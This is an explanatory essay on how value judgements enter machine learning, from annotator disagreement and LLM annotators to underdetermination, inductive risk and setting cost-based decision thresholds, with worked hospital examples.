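Developers traditionally treated disagreement between annotators as noise. On this view, every item has one right answer, annotators sometimes miss it by accident, and combining their answers cancels out the accidents. If each of three annotators is right with probability p, independently of the others, a majority vote is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

With p = 0.8, this is 0.896, so the vote is more reliable than any of the annotators.

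The argument is sound when its assumptions hold, but they often don't. Krause's graders didn't make independent mistakes, because a speck of dust on a camera can lead several people to make the same mistake across many images. And some tasks may have no single right answer. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) recounts how researchers came to doubt that there is always one. Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski, for example, studied a task that had seemed fairly objective, judging whether one sentence follows from another. People still disagreed as more ratings came in, and noise alone couldn't explain the disagreement.

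Treating the majority's answer as correct can also make experts look worse than they are. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) models each expert as a biased coin that lands on the majority's answer with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.8, an expert who grades 100 scans has less than a 1% chance of scoring 90 or more. A company whose tool scores 92% could truthfully advertise that it beats such experts, even though the score shows only that the tool is better at guessing what most experts would say.

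Perspectivism is the view that developers should keep annotators' differing judgements instead of reducing them to one label. Suppose ten people label a comment, and only the three women among them call it sexist. A majority vote labels the comment as not sexist, and a model trained on many such labels learns to treat the women's judgement as a mistake.

*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) distinguishes two versions. Weak perspectivists may give some annotators more weight than others but still produce one label. Strong perspectivists keep the whole distribution of answers and study it in its own right. (*Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) uses the same terms differently, so that even the weak version keeps each annotator's label.)

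One way to build a model from such data is to train it on the proportion of annotators who chose each label. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), which concerns the task of identifying how sentences connect to each other, reports that recent studies of this task consistently found this better than training on majority labels. Another way is to train the model to predict how a particular annotator would label an item, sometimes using details such as the annotator's age or gender.

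Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, builds on such models. The developer specifies a jury, perhaps six women and six men, and the system predicts how each juror would label the item and combines the predictions into a verdict. Under a majority vote, whose views count depends on who happened to sign up as an annotator. Jury learning makes the developer choose openly whose views count, but it doesn't determine who should be on the jury.

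Keeping every perspective in the data shows people what they are deciding between, but a retinal screening service still has to refer a patient or not, and a moderator still has to delete a comment or leave it up. Paul Röttger and colleagues, whose work Balagopalan and colleagues discuss, recommend settling the purpose of the labels before annotation starts. A team can ask annotators for their own beliefs about what is hateful and expect the answers to vary, or it can ask them to apply one written policy and try to remove the variation. If the team doesn't make clear which it wants, it can't tell whether disagreement in its data reflects real differences in belief or a problem with the labelling.

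### When is an annotator simply wrong?

The obvious objection to perspectivism is that some annotators are just wrong. If a grader overlooks a microaneurysm, the label is a mistake and there is no need to preserve it as a perspective.

Perspectivists can accept this. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) defines an annotation error as a label given for an invalid reason, such as carelessness or a misunderstood instruction. It reports an analysis of two datasets in which people compared chatbot answers. More than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. That proportion is low, but the task asked people what they preferred. The proportion is probably much higher for retinal scans, where missed bulges and dust explained many of the differences.

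To check for error, a team can show an annotator the same item again a month later, since someone who answers differently each time is unlikely to be expressing a considered view. It can also look for patterns between annotators. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates the difficulty of an item, the general stance of an annotator and how particular annotators relate to each other. In its case study, certain pairs consistently agreed or disagreed, which random mistakes wouldn't produce.

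Consistency rules out carelessness, but it doesn't show that an annotator is right. A grader who mistakes lens dust for bleeding will make the same mistake on every image from that camera. Researchers can learn more by asking annotators for their reasons, as some now do in an extra round of annotation, and then showing them what they may have missed. If a grader says "I thought that speck was blood" and changes her answer, she made an error. If she says that so many haemorrhages should count as severe, and still thinks so after hearing her colleagues, she and her colleagues disagree about the scale.

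This works well among retina specialists because they learned in training which reasons are good. It works less well for the comment that three women called sexist. Suppose one of the men explains that the comment is a harmless joke. The annotators disagree partly about whether that reason is valid, so the team can't classify his label as an error without taking a moral position. Somebody has to make a value judgement to separate errors from differences of opinion, unless a profession has agreed on what counts as a good reason and can separate them on its own authority.

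### Who decides what the labels mean?

Many of these remedies assume that annotators say what they think, but in industry they often have little opportunity to. In 2019, Miceli and colleagues did several weeks of fieldwork at the Buenos Aires annotation company and a smaller one in Sofia, and held 24 interviews there and at other firms. Both companies hire people from poor or vulnerable groups. Annotators in Buenos Aires earned $1.70 an hour, the legal minimum at the time.

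Nearly all the workers in Sofia were refugees from the Middle East. One client wanted them to label faces in photographs by sex, age and ethnicity. Its emailed instructions listed two sexes and seven ethnicities, including Chinese, Korean and Latino, but had no obvious place for people from the Middle East. Yet the annotators said the work was easy, and the project manager remembered that nobody had asked him any questions about it.

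When annotators did have questions, they passed them up a hierarchy, which in Buenos Aires ran from reviewer to team leader to quality analysts to client. Staff at both companies, and managers at three others, defined quality roughly as what the client expected. Even at the petrol station, where the client had left the categories open, the team tried to guess which ones the client would like.

If ten annotators follow the same email, they may agree almost perfectly, and the dataset will look reliable by the usual statistics. Their agreement shows that they understood the email, but not that its seven ethnicities are a sensible way to divide humanity.

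A client's control over labels can be reasonable. A hospital that pays for retinal grading should be able to insist on the scale its doctors use, and Miceli and colleagues don't claim that standardising labels is harmful in itself. They worry more about cases where profit is the only guide, and staff told them that clients would probably not pay for work on bias. Their study covers a few companies and didn't measure how much the labels would have changed under other instructions. Still, it would take little effort to follow their recommendation that every dataset come with a record of whose product it serves, whose reasoning is behind the categories, and who resolved the disagreements.

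### Language models as annotators

Developers now often use large language models to annotate data. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) summarises some of the early comparisons with human annotators, which used models now long out of date. In one, ChatGPT-3.5 did better than crowdworkers but worse than trained annotators. In another, ChatGPT-4 did better than both.

More recent work suggests that language models struggle with much the same items as people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models agree with people more on tasks where people agree with each other, and that disagreements cluster on the same texts. A model that disagrees with a human annotator therefore isn't necessarily wrong. A team could run several models and send people the texts on which the models disagree.

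Models can also have faults of their own. Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, tested 17 models on hate speech in Bangla and found bias and unstable judgements, with smaller models often more consistent than larger ones. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found that a bias towards socially desirable answers distorted estimates of how common something is. It recommends checking each type of error against a trusted sample before using a model, because average accuracy can hide the problem. For example, if 5% of comments are hateful, a model that labels nothing as hateful is 95% accurate.

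People usually produce that trusted sample, so the team again has to choose them and decide what to do when they disagree. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four language models and two clinicians judged whether a medical AI's responses were appropriate when important information was missing. The researchers tried several rules for combining the models' votes and measured agreement with each clinician on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

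Agreement with the stricter clinician was 0.30 when votes from two of the four models were enough to pass a response, 0.39 when it took three, and 0.56 when it took all four. For the other clinician, the figures were 0.35, 0.33 and 0.38. The sample was small and the margins of error overlap, so the differences may be partly due to chance. Even when all four models passed a response, the stricter clinician agreed only 74% of the time, and the other 84%. A developer who wants the models to match the stricter clinician has some reason to require unanimity, but first has to explain why that clinician's standard is the right one.

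## Does learning from data itself require value judgements?

Suppose the hospital has chosen readmission as its target and a clerk has checked every label. An engineer then gives the records to a learning algorithm, which returns a rule for scoring new patients. Some philosophers argue that this step can't be neutral, even if the algorithm only finds patterns in the facts it receives. Students already encounter this argument. Sterkenburg quotes a 2023 textbook in which Simon Prince wrote that the use of inductive inference makes machine-learning models "deeply value-laden".

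If that is right, better targets and cleaner labels could never make a tool value-free. Even the program that read zip codes would depend on value judgements in how it learned.

### Two kinds of patient nobody has seen

Suppose the hospital records only whether each patient is over 80, lives alone, and was admitted in the past year. That makes eight possible kinds of patient, and the hospital has seen all of them except those with three "yes" answers and those with none. Patients with one "yes" never came back, and patients with two always did. Real patients of the same kind don't all fare alike, but ignoring this keeps the example small.

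Four rules fit these records perfectly. They agree about the six kinds of patient in the records and differ only on whether patients of both, neither, or just one of the other two kinds will come back. Philosophers call this underdetermination, because the evidence leaves more than one conclusion open. The problem is much larger for a real tool. Twenty yes-or-no facts make 1,048,576 kinds of patient, and a hospital with 30,000 records has seen at most 30,000 of them.

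A learning algorithm still returns one rule, so something besides the records must determine which. Computer scientists call this the algorithm's inductive bias, where "bias" does not mean unfairness. The no-free-lunch theorems show that every learning algorithm needs one. In one version, for any algorithm with limited data, there is some possible situation in which it will probably do badly. An algorithm does well in a particular situation because its assumptions suit that situation.

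In an older version, published in 1996, David Wolpert averages over all possible situations and finds that no algorithm beats any other on unseen cases. In the small example, the two unseen kinds of patient could turn out in four ways, and any algorithm gets one of the two right on average. But weighting the four outcomes equally amounts to assuming that we can learn nothing about the unseen patients from the familiar ones. Sterkenburg objects that this begs the question, since it assumes a world in which nobody could learn anything.

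The objection does not change the general point that learning from data requires assumptions. Andrews (2025) likewise argues in *The Immortal Science of ML* that machine learning needs conceptual or theoretical resources before it can infer anything. But an assumption can be a theory about patients without being a judgement about what is good or fair, so a further argument is needed to show that learning requires value judgements.

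### Johnson's argument

The best-developed version of this argument is in Gabbrielle Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (a different Johnson from Verdicchio's co-author). She asks whether even a superhuman engineer, free of worldly pressures, could make a value-free algorithm, so her question isn't about whether real engineers are greedy or careless.

Johnson's argument starts from underdetermination. Science and machine learning both draw conclusions that go beyond their data, so both need assumptions that the data don't supply. Johnson calls these assumptions "canons of inference". The philosopher Thomas Kuhn listed some that scientists use to choose between theories, such as accuracy and simplicity. A defender of the value-free ideal can admit that engineers need canons but insist that they use only epistemic ones such as these. Johnson replies that nobody can cleanly separate the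 epistemic canons from the social and political ones. She gives two arguments for this, both drawn from Helen Longino's work.

The justification argument concerns why someone adopts a canon. Kuhn's list favours theories that agree with what scientists already accept. Longino contrasted this with a feminist preference for novelty, on the ground that accepted theories have often helped to keep women subordinate. That is a political reason for preferring novelty. But Longino argued that preferring consistency in the same setting is political too, because it means accepting the status quo. If choosing between the lists takes political reasons, neither list is purely epistemic.

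An engineer faces a similar choice between a model with a fixed form, such as a points score, and a flexible one that can follow the data more closely. She might choose the points score because it is simpler. If somebody asks her why simplicity matters here, Johnson expects her to appeal to the program's purpose and where people will use it, which are partly social matters. She could keep giving reasons, but justification has to stop somewhere, and Johnson suggests that the decision to stop is itself practical.

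The constitutive argument is about what following a canon, such as simplicity, amounts to in a particular setting. Johnson's example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992. The trials didn't account for average differences between men's and women's metabolism, and the recommended dose was the same for both. Twenty years later, researchers found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice as much as they should, so many women were still impaired when they drove the next morning. Treating everyone alike was simpler, but Johnson argues that in a society that takes men as the standard case, preferring simplicity means taking on that society's values. An engineer can do this unintentionally, just as someone who uses a zip code can unintentionally use race.

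The Ambien case shows that a preference for simplicity can hide an injustice, but it is weaker evidence that simplicity is a political value. "One dose suits both sexes" is a false factual claim, and a researcher who cared only about accuracy would have had reason to reject it once she looked at the women separately. Social values help explain why nobody looked for so long, but we don't need them to explain what was wrong with the dose.

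John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, objects to calling criteria like simplicity "values", because people usually think of values as ends, while these criteria are means of getting closer to the truth. If simplicity is a means, whether it works in a given case is a question of fact.

### Dotan's argument from no free lunch

Johnson's examples come from sexism, medicine and criminal justice, so a critic could reply that values matter only in politically sensitive subjects. Ravit Dotan explained in a conference abstract, *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values*, that she wanted an argument that avoids this reply. She based hers on a theorem, which holds regardless of the subject or who does the research.

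In *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, Dotan (2020) starts from the claim that predictive accuracy can't favour one hypothesis over another unless we assume something about the problem. She then asks whether another epistemic virtue, such as simplicity, could do so. The usual defence of simplicity, that simple theories tend to predict better, relies on accuracy and so has the same problem. Simplicity would therefore need a separate defence. Dotan concludes that non-epistemic values are the natural basis for choosing between hypotheses.

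The four rules for the hospital show where this goes wrong. Someone who cares about frail patients might want the tool to flag both unseen kinds of patient, to be safe. That concern could be a good reason to phone those patients, but it doesn't make them any more likely to come back, so we can't use it to work out which of the four rules is true.

Sterkenburg makes a more general version of this point. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nothing ultimately justifies our expectation that the future will resemble the past. If he was right, inductive assumptions have no ultimate justification, and social values can't provide one, because that would solve Hume's problem. A lack of epistemic reasons doesn't by itself turn values into reasons for believing something. Dotan, however, thinks her challenge is distinct from Hume's.

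### Assumptions that come from knowing the subject

The hospital can better choose between the four rules by using its doctors' belief that being over 80, living alone and having a recent admission never make a return less likely. If they are right, patients with three yeses will come back, since those with two did, and patients with none will stay away, since those with one did. Only one of the four rules fits both the records and this belief. The belief could be mistaken, but it is about patients' health, not about what anybody deserves.

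This is the main idea in Sterkenburg's reply to Johnson and Dotan. In one of his examples, adapted from Norton, a chemist examines a sample of a salt and infers that every sample of that salt has the same crystal form. The chemist can do this because of an established principle that each crystalline substance has its own characteristic form. Dotan is right that the assumption must come from outside the data, but people can adopt it because they think it is true.

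Sterkenburg also relies on a distinction from Sterkenburg and Grünwald's *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (2022). They argue that the theorems seem to undermine every algorithm only if we think of algorithms as purely data-driven. Many standard algorithms are better understood as a general learning rule that needs a model, meaning a set of assumptions about the problem, each time someone applies it. The rule can be justified even though no set of assumptions suits every problem.

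A basic learning rule is to take a list of candidate rules and pick the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training records. Theorists can prove how well this works. For a finite list H with |H| candidates, it is enough to have

n ≥ (2/ε²) × ln(2|H|/δ)

records. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule's error rate on new patients will be within ε of the best rate that any rule on the list could achieve. The proof assumes that old and new patients are independent draws from the same population, but nothing else about what that population is like.

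With ε and δ both at 0.05, a list of 1,000 candidate rules requires about 8,500 records, which the hospital collects in under nine months. A list of every possible rule based on twenty yes-or-no facts requires about 580 million records, or more than 48,000 years of discharges.

The engineer can therefore defend a preference for a short list without mentioning politics, because simplicity in this setting is a condition for a guarantee about accuracy. The theorem isn't circular in the way that Dotan's argument would suggest, because it guarantees only that the chosen rule will be nearly as good as the best one *on the list*. If all 1,000 candidates are inaccurate, the chosen rule will be too, so the engineer has to know something about patients to draw up a good list.

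Bayesian learning works similarly. A Bayesian starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called a prior, and updates it as evidence comes in:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis and E is the evidence. The doctors' beliefs about patients go into the prior, P(H), while the formula stays the same for every subject. One argument for using probabilities this way is that anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability would accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Critics answer that losing money is a practical problem, not an epistemic one. Other philosophers defend the approach on grounds of accuracy, but their arguments require choosing how to measure accuracy.

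Johnson could reply that the hospital's engineer still chooses to use these methods in a particular social setting. That is true, but the engineer can rely on a justification that mathematicians developed without any particular hospital in mind. Sterkenburg thinks Johnson moves too quickly from the setting in which people use a method to the reasons that support it.

### How LeCun's team built the digit reader

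Engineers can't simply apply a theorem, and Sterkenburg uses the digit reader that LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to show what else goes into the learning. He doesn't present the program as value-free, since the team chose the problem partly for its practical value, and a post office that adopted such a program would be replacing the people who read the zip codes.

The team used a neural network, which is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The network's layout determines which rules it can learn, just as the engineer's list of candidates does. The team based the layout on what it knew about shapes. A system can recognise a digit by finding small features, such as the end of a stroke, and combining them. A feature that is useful in one corner of the image is probably useful elsewhere too, and a seven shifted slightly to the left is still a seven.

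A convolutional network builds these facts in by using the same small detector all over the image. Suppose a detector examines patches of 5 by 5 pixels at 64 positions. It would need 1,600 weights if each position had its own set, but it needs only 25 if all positions share one. LeCun and colleagues justified sharing weights by arguing from learning theory that a network with fewer free weights is more likely to read new digits correctly.

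As a compromise, the team trained the network to minimise squared error instead of the number of reading mistakes, the more natural aim. A tiny change in one weight usually changes no answers, so counting mistakes doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. Squared error does, because it changes smoothly as the outputs change.

Squared error and the number of correct readings can rank networks differently. Suppose a network should output 1 for a seven, and we count anything above 0.5 as a correct reading. Network A gives 0.51 for each of ten sevens. It reads them all correctly, but its total squared error is 10 × 0.49² = 2.40. Network B gives 0.95 for nine of them and 0.40 for the tenth. It misreads one, but its total squared error is only 9 × 0.05² + 0.60² = 0.38. Training that minimises squared error would favour B. Perhaps B is better, since A only just got its answers right, but the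 facts about handwriting don't determine that error should be measured this way.

The table sorts the team's choices by the reasons for them, largely following Sterkenburg's discussion.

| Choice | Reasons | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Reading zip codes by machine | Practical value | Non-epistemic |
| Treating mail from Buffalo as representative | Real handwriting; a judgement that one city's mail was good enough | Mixed |
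| A convolutional layout | Knowledge about shapes | Epistemic |
| Few free weights | Better prospects on new digits | Epistemic |
| Remaining details of the layout | Knowledge about shapes; ease of computing | Mixed |
| Squared error | A stand-in for accuracy that a computer can minimise | Mixed |
| Random starting weights in a certain range | Suits the network's formula, but other choices might do as well | Mixed |
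| Putting the program to use | Cost of clerks; harm from misdirected letters | Non-epistemic |

Sterkenburg concludes that non-epistemic reasons inevitably enter when people turn a learning theory into a working program. He leaves open whether computing convenience is a value in the same sense as justice. For the digit reader, the test that Kraemer and her co-authors proposed suggests that this question matters little, because people with different politics would have no reason to prefer different starting weights.

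### When convenience costs somebody something

The same kind of choice can matter much more in a hospital. Imagine 1,000 patients, 50 of whom are on dialysis. A points score predicts correctly for 90% of the other patients but only 60% of those on dialysis, whose risks don't add up in the usual way. A more flexible model is right for 88% of the others and 90% of the dialysis patients. Overall, the points score predicts correctly for 885 patients and the flexible model for 881, so an algorithm that minimises total mistakes will select the points score.

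An engineer who calls the points score more accurate is correct, but the total counts every patient's error equally, so a small gain for 950 people can outweigh a large loss for 50. Someone who thinks the tool should work reasonably well for every group has good reason to want the other model, and better evidence about dialysis won't change her mind. This example supports Johnson's argument better than the Ambien example does, because both sides already know all the facts.

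Sterkenburg can answer that this dispute is about the goal of learning, not how to generalise from data. On his account, a fairness requirement refines what counts as success, and the engineer should settle it before choosing a learning algorithm. That seems right in principle, but he admits that the goal is hard to keep separate from the method in practice. For example, LeCun's team chose the digit reader's measure of error partly because the training method needed a smooth one.

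Even familiar technical aims leave choices of this sort. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, distinguishes specifying a value from choosing between values. Engineers may agree that a program should use few computing resources, but they can measure this by running time, arithmetical operations or passes through the data. They may also want data that are both complete and representative, but find that the clinics serving poorer areas have records with a lot of missing data. They then have to decide how much missing data to accept in order to include those patients.

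Engineers inherit other choices largely from their field. Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, argue that when deep learning became popular after an image-recognition contest in 2012, researchers also began to test models mainly where data and computing power were plentiful. Deep learning does best under those conditions, while simpler models often do better with small datasets. Dotan and Milli think that this way of testing favours large organisations and counts against privacy and the environment. A hospital that adopts deep learning because it does best on the usual tests may have to pool records with other hospitals to get enough data. If a points-based score would have predicted just as well from the hospital's own records, patients could reasonably ask why their records were shared.

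### How much depends on this argument?

The case against neutral tools depends very little on the argument from underdetermination. Black patients got fewer places in extra-care programmes because developers chose to predict spending, and that would still be true if learning from data were perfectly neutral. The two nurses disagreed about need even though they already knew every patient's chances and had nothing left to infer. The argument from inductive risk, which concerns the harm that mistakes can do, does not depend on underdetermination either. Sterkenburg notes that philosophers generally consider inductive risk the stronger argument.

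In a 2024 draft, Sterkenburg argued that underdetermination doesn't warrant the general conclusion that machine-learning algorithms are value-laden. He isn't defending the view that these tools are value-free, though. By December 2025 he was also stressing how practical choices bring values in, and the article appeared in that form in April 2026.

Johnson's claim about the superhuman engineer does depend on the argument. Even with a fixed goal, perfect labels and unlimited computing power, that engineer would have to make assumptions because of underdetermination, but it wouldn't follow that any of them had to be moral or political. Real engineers have none of these advantages, so the claim matters less for them than it seems to.

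*Demarcating value demarcation in ML* calls the value-free ideal "dead and buried" in machine learning and asks which influences of values are legitimate. To answer that, people need to distinguish between the kinds of reasons for a choice. The hospital's engineer may have chosen a points score because she believes that risks add up, which doctors can check. But if she chose it because it was cheaper to build, the managers should decide whether the saving is worth the mistakes about patients on dialysis.

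## Which mistakes are worse, and where is that decided?

The follow-up tool will make two kinds of mistake, whichever learning method the hospital's engineer picks. It will flag some patients who would have stayed well without a call (false alarms), and it will leave out some who come back as emergencies (misses). Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, so somebody has to judge how bad each is.

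Philosophers call the general version of this the argument from inductive risk. Anyone who accepts a conclusion on incomplete evidence may be wrong, and how much evidence is enough depends partly on the harm a mistake would do. The argument applies even when everyone agrees on the evidence.

### Poisonous drugs and belt buckles

Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) gave the argument its classic form. Rudner thought earlier arguments that science involves value judgements were too weak because they relied on scientists' choice of problems or their personal feelings, which defenders of neutral science could treat as separate from its method.

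Rudner argued that the scientific method itself requires value judgements. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but no amount of evidence completely proves one. Before accepting a hypothesis, a scientist therefore has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how serious a mistake would be "in the typically ethical sense". In his examples from factory testing, we would want very strong evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison, but could accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound on much weaker evidence.

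Johnson gives an example from machine learning. A program that detects people could be acceptable for switching on office lights if it were right 75% of the time, but it would need to be nearly perfect for stopping a self-driving car.

Scientists often avoid this decision by following a convention. Many count a result as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook's remark that there was "nothing sacred" about the three customary levels (5%, 1% and 0.3%). The convention still determines how much risk of a false alarm researchers accept.

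His claim was about what a full account of scientific method must include. He thought it was up to sociologists and psychologists to find out whether working scientists consciously make these judgements. But he did wonder how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had been that their first atomic explosion wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone had asked why that degree of certainty was enough.

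### Jeffrey's doctor and vet

Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose tests on a sample of polio vaccine make it very probable that the whole batch is free of active virus. A doctor is deciding whether to give the vaccine to a child, and a vet is deciding whether to give it to a monkey. The probability might be high enough for the monkey but too low for the child. If the scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, either the doctor or the vet gets bad advice. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't help, because the vet would then throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys.

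Jeffrey proposed that the scientist give both of them the same probability and let each weigh the consequences. This is also the engineer's best defence. If the follow-up tool reports that a patient has a 31% chance of readmission, it seems to leave the value judgement to the hospital.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that it is p, which could also be wrong. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he counted this among the weightiest objections to his view, along with the lack of a satisfactory theory of probability. He also admitted that his account didn't look much like real science, since physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations without a probability beside them. He wrote that these difficulties might be fatal to his account but wouldn't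 save the view that scientists accept hypotheses.

Philosophers still disagree about whether the need to risk error forces scientists to make non-epistemic value judgements. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, uses an idealised Bayesian setting to argue that it doesn't force a "perfect scientist" to do so. Johnson considers whether a computer could come closer to this ideal than a human scientist, since a program can calculate a probability without deciding to believe anything. She leaves the question open, but notes the philosopher Daniel Steel's argument that inductive risk returns in complex Bayesian analyses, because people must choose between types of probability distribution and can choose wrongly.

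### Accepting a hypothesis without acting on it

Isaac Levi rejected both positions in a 1960 article, reprinted as *Must the scientist make value judgements?* (1984). He argued that scientists do accept hypotheses and can do so without consulting their own values.

Audi (1982), in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, sets out Levi's reasons. Accepting a hypothesis is different from acting on it for a particular purpose, and a scientist can accept one with no practical purpose in mind. She needs some minimum probability to accept it, but that minimum can come from her field's rules of inference instead of her feelings about the consequences. Committing herself to those rules may involve a value judgement, but she needn't make any more after that. Levi did not settle whether the rules would give every scientist the same minimum.

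Audi agrees with much of this and applies it to the drug. A scientist could accept that the drug isn't poisonous but oppose its general use until further tests are done. She might also take it herself if her life depended on it. Audi concludes that scientists need a standard for accepting hypotheses, but that Rudner never showed this standard had to be moral.

This seems a good reply for a chemist who wants to know what a substance is made of, but it helps the hospital's engineer less, because a yes-or-no tool hardly accepts anything in Levi's sense. When the team tested the follow-up tool on 1,000 past patients, it left 940 off the list, and 90 of those had come back as emergencies. Nobody at the hospital believes that every patient off the list will stay well. Being off the list only means that no nurse phones, so the tool's "no" is already a decision about what to do.

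### Mistakes made before anyone sees a probability

The name "inductive risk" comes from the philosopher Carl Hempel, who used it in 1965. Hempel held that a value judgement can never be evidence for a hypothesis. But he thought that nobody can write a sensible rule for accepting hypotheses without saying how good or bad each of the four possible outcomes is: accepting a true hypothesis, rejecting a false one, accepting a false one and rejecting a true one.

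Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) extended the argument to earlier stages of research. Scientists can also make mistakes in choosing a method, recording data and interpreting results. One of her examples is laboratory research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in animals. Some animals get cancer without any exposure, so researchers must decide how large a difference between the exposed and unexposed groups counts as an effect. A strict standard makes them less likely to blame a harmless chemical but more likely to clear a dangerous one. They can reduce both risks by testing more animals, but with a fixed number of animals, reducing one risk increases the other.

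This gives Douglas a strong answer to Jeffrey. A regulator who receives only the final result can't reconsider the risks that scientists took while producing it, because she never hears about them. Douglas also points out that people treat scientists' statements as authoritative and act on them. She argues that if scientists could ignore the predictable consequences of their mistakes, they would be exempt from a moral responsibility that everyone else has.

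Her account limits how values may be used. The harm that would follow from wrongly calling dioxin harmless is a reason to ask for more evidence before concluding that it is harmless, but hoping that it is harmless is no reason to conclude so.

The hospital's team took a similar risk when it labelled its data. If it recorded a 0 for patients who went to a different hospital in an emergency, the tool's probabilities will be too low for people who live near another hospital. A manager who sees a score of 0.08 for one of them can't know it is too low, however carefully she weighs misses against false alarms.

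### From two costs to a threshold

Jeffrey held that the rational choice is the one with the higher expected value. For a yes-or-no decision, this gives an exact rule for setting the threshold.

Let p be the probability that a patient will come back as an emergency. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, where "cost" includes any kind of harm, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the patient is a mistake only if he would have stayed well, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving him out is a mistake only if he comes back, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. The hospital should flag him when

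(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. If they are equally bad, it is 0.5.

By the same rule, a threshold of t implies that a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. The engineer left the threshold at its default of 0.5, which implies that missing an emergency readmission is no worse than making an unnecessary phone call, though she would probably disagree.

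The hospital can use professional knowledge to learn a great deal about the consequences of these mistakes, such as how long a call takes and how often an emergency readmission ends in death, but not to determine how many hours of nurses' time one avoided emergency is worth.

The rule also assumes that a miss is equally bad for every patient. This is false for the two patients whose risks the nurses knew exactly, since a call would prevent 0.05 readmissions on average for the one at 60% and 0.15 for the one at 30%. If preventing one readmission is worth ten calls, a call must prevent at least 0.1 readmissions on average to be worthwhile. A hospital that cares only about preventing readmissions should therefore phone the patient at 30% and not the one at 60%, and no threshold on risk will produce that result.

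### Weighing mistakes during training

The philosopher Koray Karaca argues that developers of yes-or-no classifiers must weigh mistakes even earlier, while building the model. Ordinary training can treat a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. In cost-sensitive training, developers assign a weight to each kind of mistake, and the algorithm searches for the model whose mistakes have the lowest total weight.

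Karaca gives the example of a bank that wants to sort loan applicants into low and high risk. If it rejects a reliable customer, it loses business, and if it accepts an unreliable one, it may lose the money it lent. A bank that is keen to take risks will give more weight to the first mistake, while a cautious bank will give more weight to the second. Training on the same records will therefore produce different models for the two banks. The records don't show how a bank weighs the two mistakes, so the developers have to find out how much of each risk it is prepared to take.

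This is a problem for Jeffrey, because the developers can't finish such a model first and leave the bank to decide the costs of errors. Karaca keeps part of Jeffrey's division of labour in testing. How closely a model's answers match the test labels is a factual question, and whether the match is good enough for the bank's purposes is a value judgement.

Karaca's argument works best for models that return only a yes or a no, as the one in his bank example does. Many models return a probability instead, so their developers can choose the threshold for a yes after training. If the probabilities are correct, this leads to the same decisions as weighting mistakes by their seriousness during training.

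Real probabilities are never quite correct, and then the loss function still matters. Squared error, for example, gives a loss of (1 − p)² for a patient who comes back and p² for one who doesn't. We can get the same losses by charging for mistakes at every possible threshold. At a threshold of t, the charge is 1 − t for a miss and t for a false alarm, which are the relative costs that would justify that threshold. A patient who comes back is a miss at every threshold above p, and one who stays well is a false alarm at every threshold up to p. Adding up the charges gives

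∫ₚ¹ (1 − t) dt = (1 − p)²/2  and  ∫₀ᵖ t dt = p²/2

which are the squared errors divided by two. Training on squared error therefore treats all thresholds as equally important. A hospital that will only ever use a threshold of 0.1 might do better with a model that is more reliable around 0.1 and less reliable around 0.5. So even developers who only want to report probabilities have some reason to ask what people will use them for, though the effect may well be small.

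### Choosing between two tools

In 2006, Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed a way of comparing medical prediction tools that takes the costs of mistakes into account. They call their measure net benefit:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of ill patients that the tool flags, FP is the number of healthy patients that it flags, and n is the total number of patients. The threshold t is the lowest probability of illness at which the user would want to act. By the threshold rule, t/(1 − t) equals C_FP/C_FN, so it expresses how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. The result is the proportion of patients whom the tool correctly flags as ill, minus a penalty for false alarms.

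Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. Tool A finds 80 of them and raises 200 false alarms. Tool B finds 60 and raises 60 false alarms. Both tools have fixed settings and output only yes or no.

At t = 0.1, each false alarm counts one-ninth as much as a miss. Tool A's net benefit is 0.08 − 0.20/9, or 0.058, and tool B's is 0.06 − 0.06/9, or 0.053, so A is better. At t = 0.5, a false alarm counts as much as a miss. Tool A then scores −0.12 and tool B scores 0, so B is better, though flagging nobody would also score 0.

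Someone who looked only at accuracy would choose B, which is right about 900 patients, over A, which is right about 780. A program that called everybody healthy would also be right about 900. A team that chooses by accuracy alone has in effect judged that missing an illness is no worse than a false alarm.

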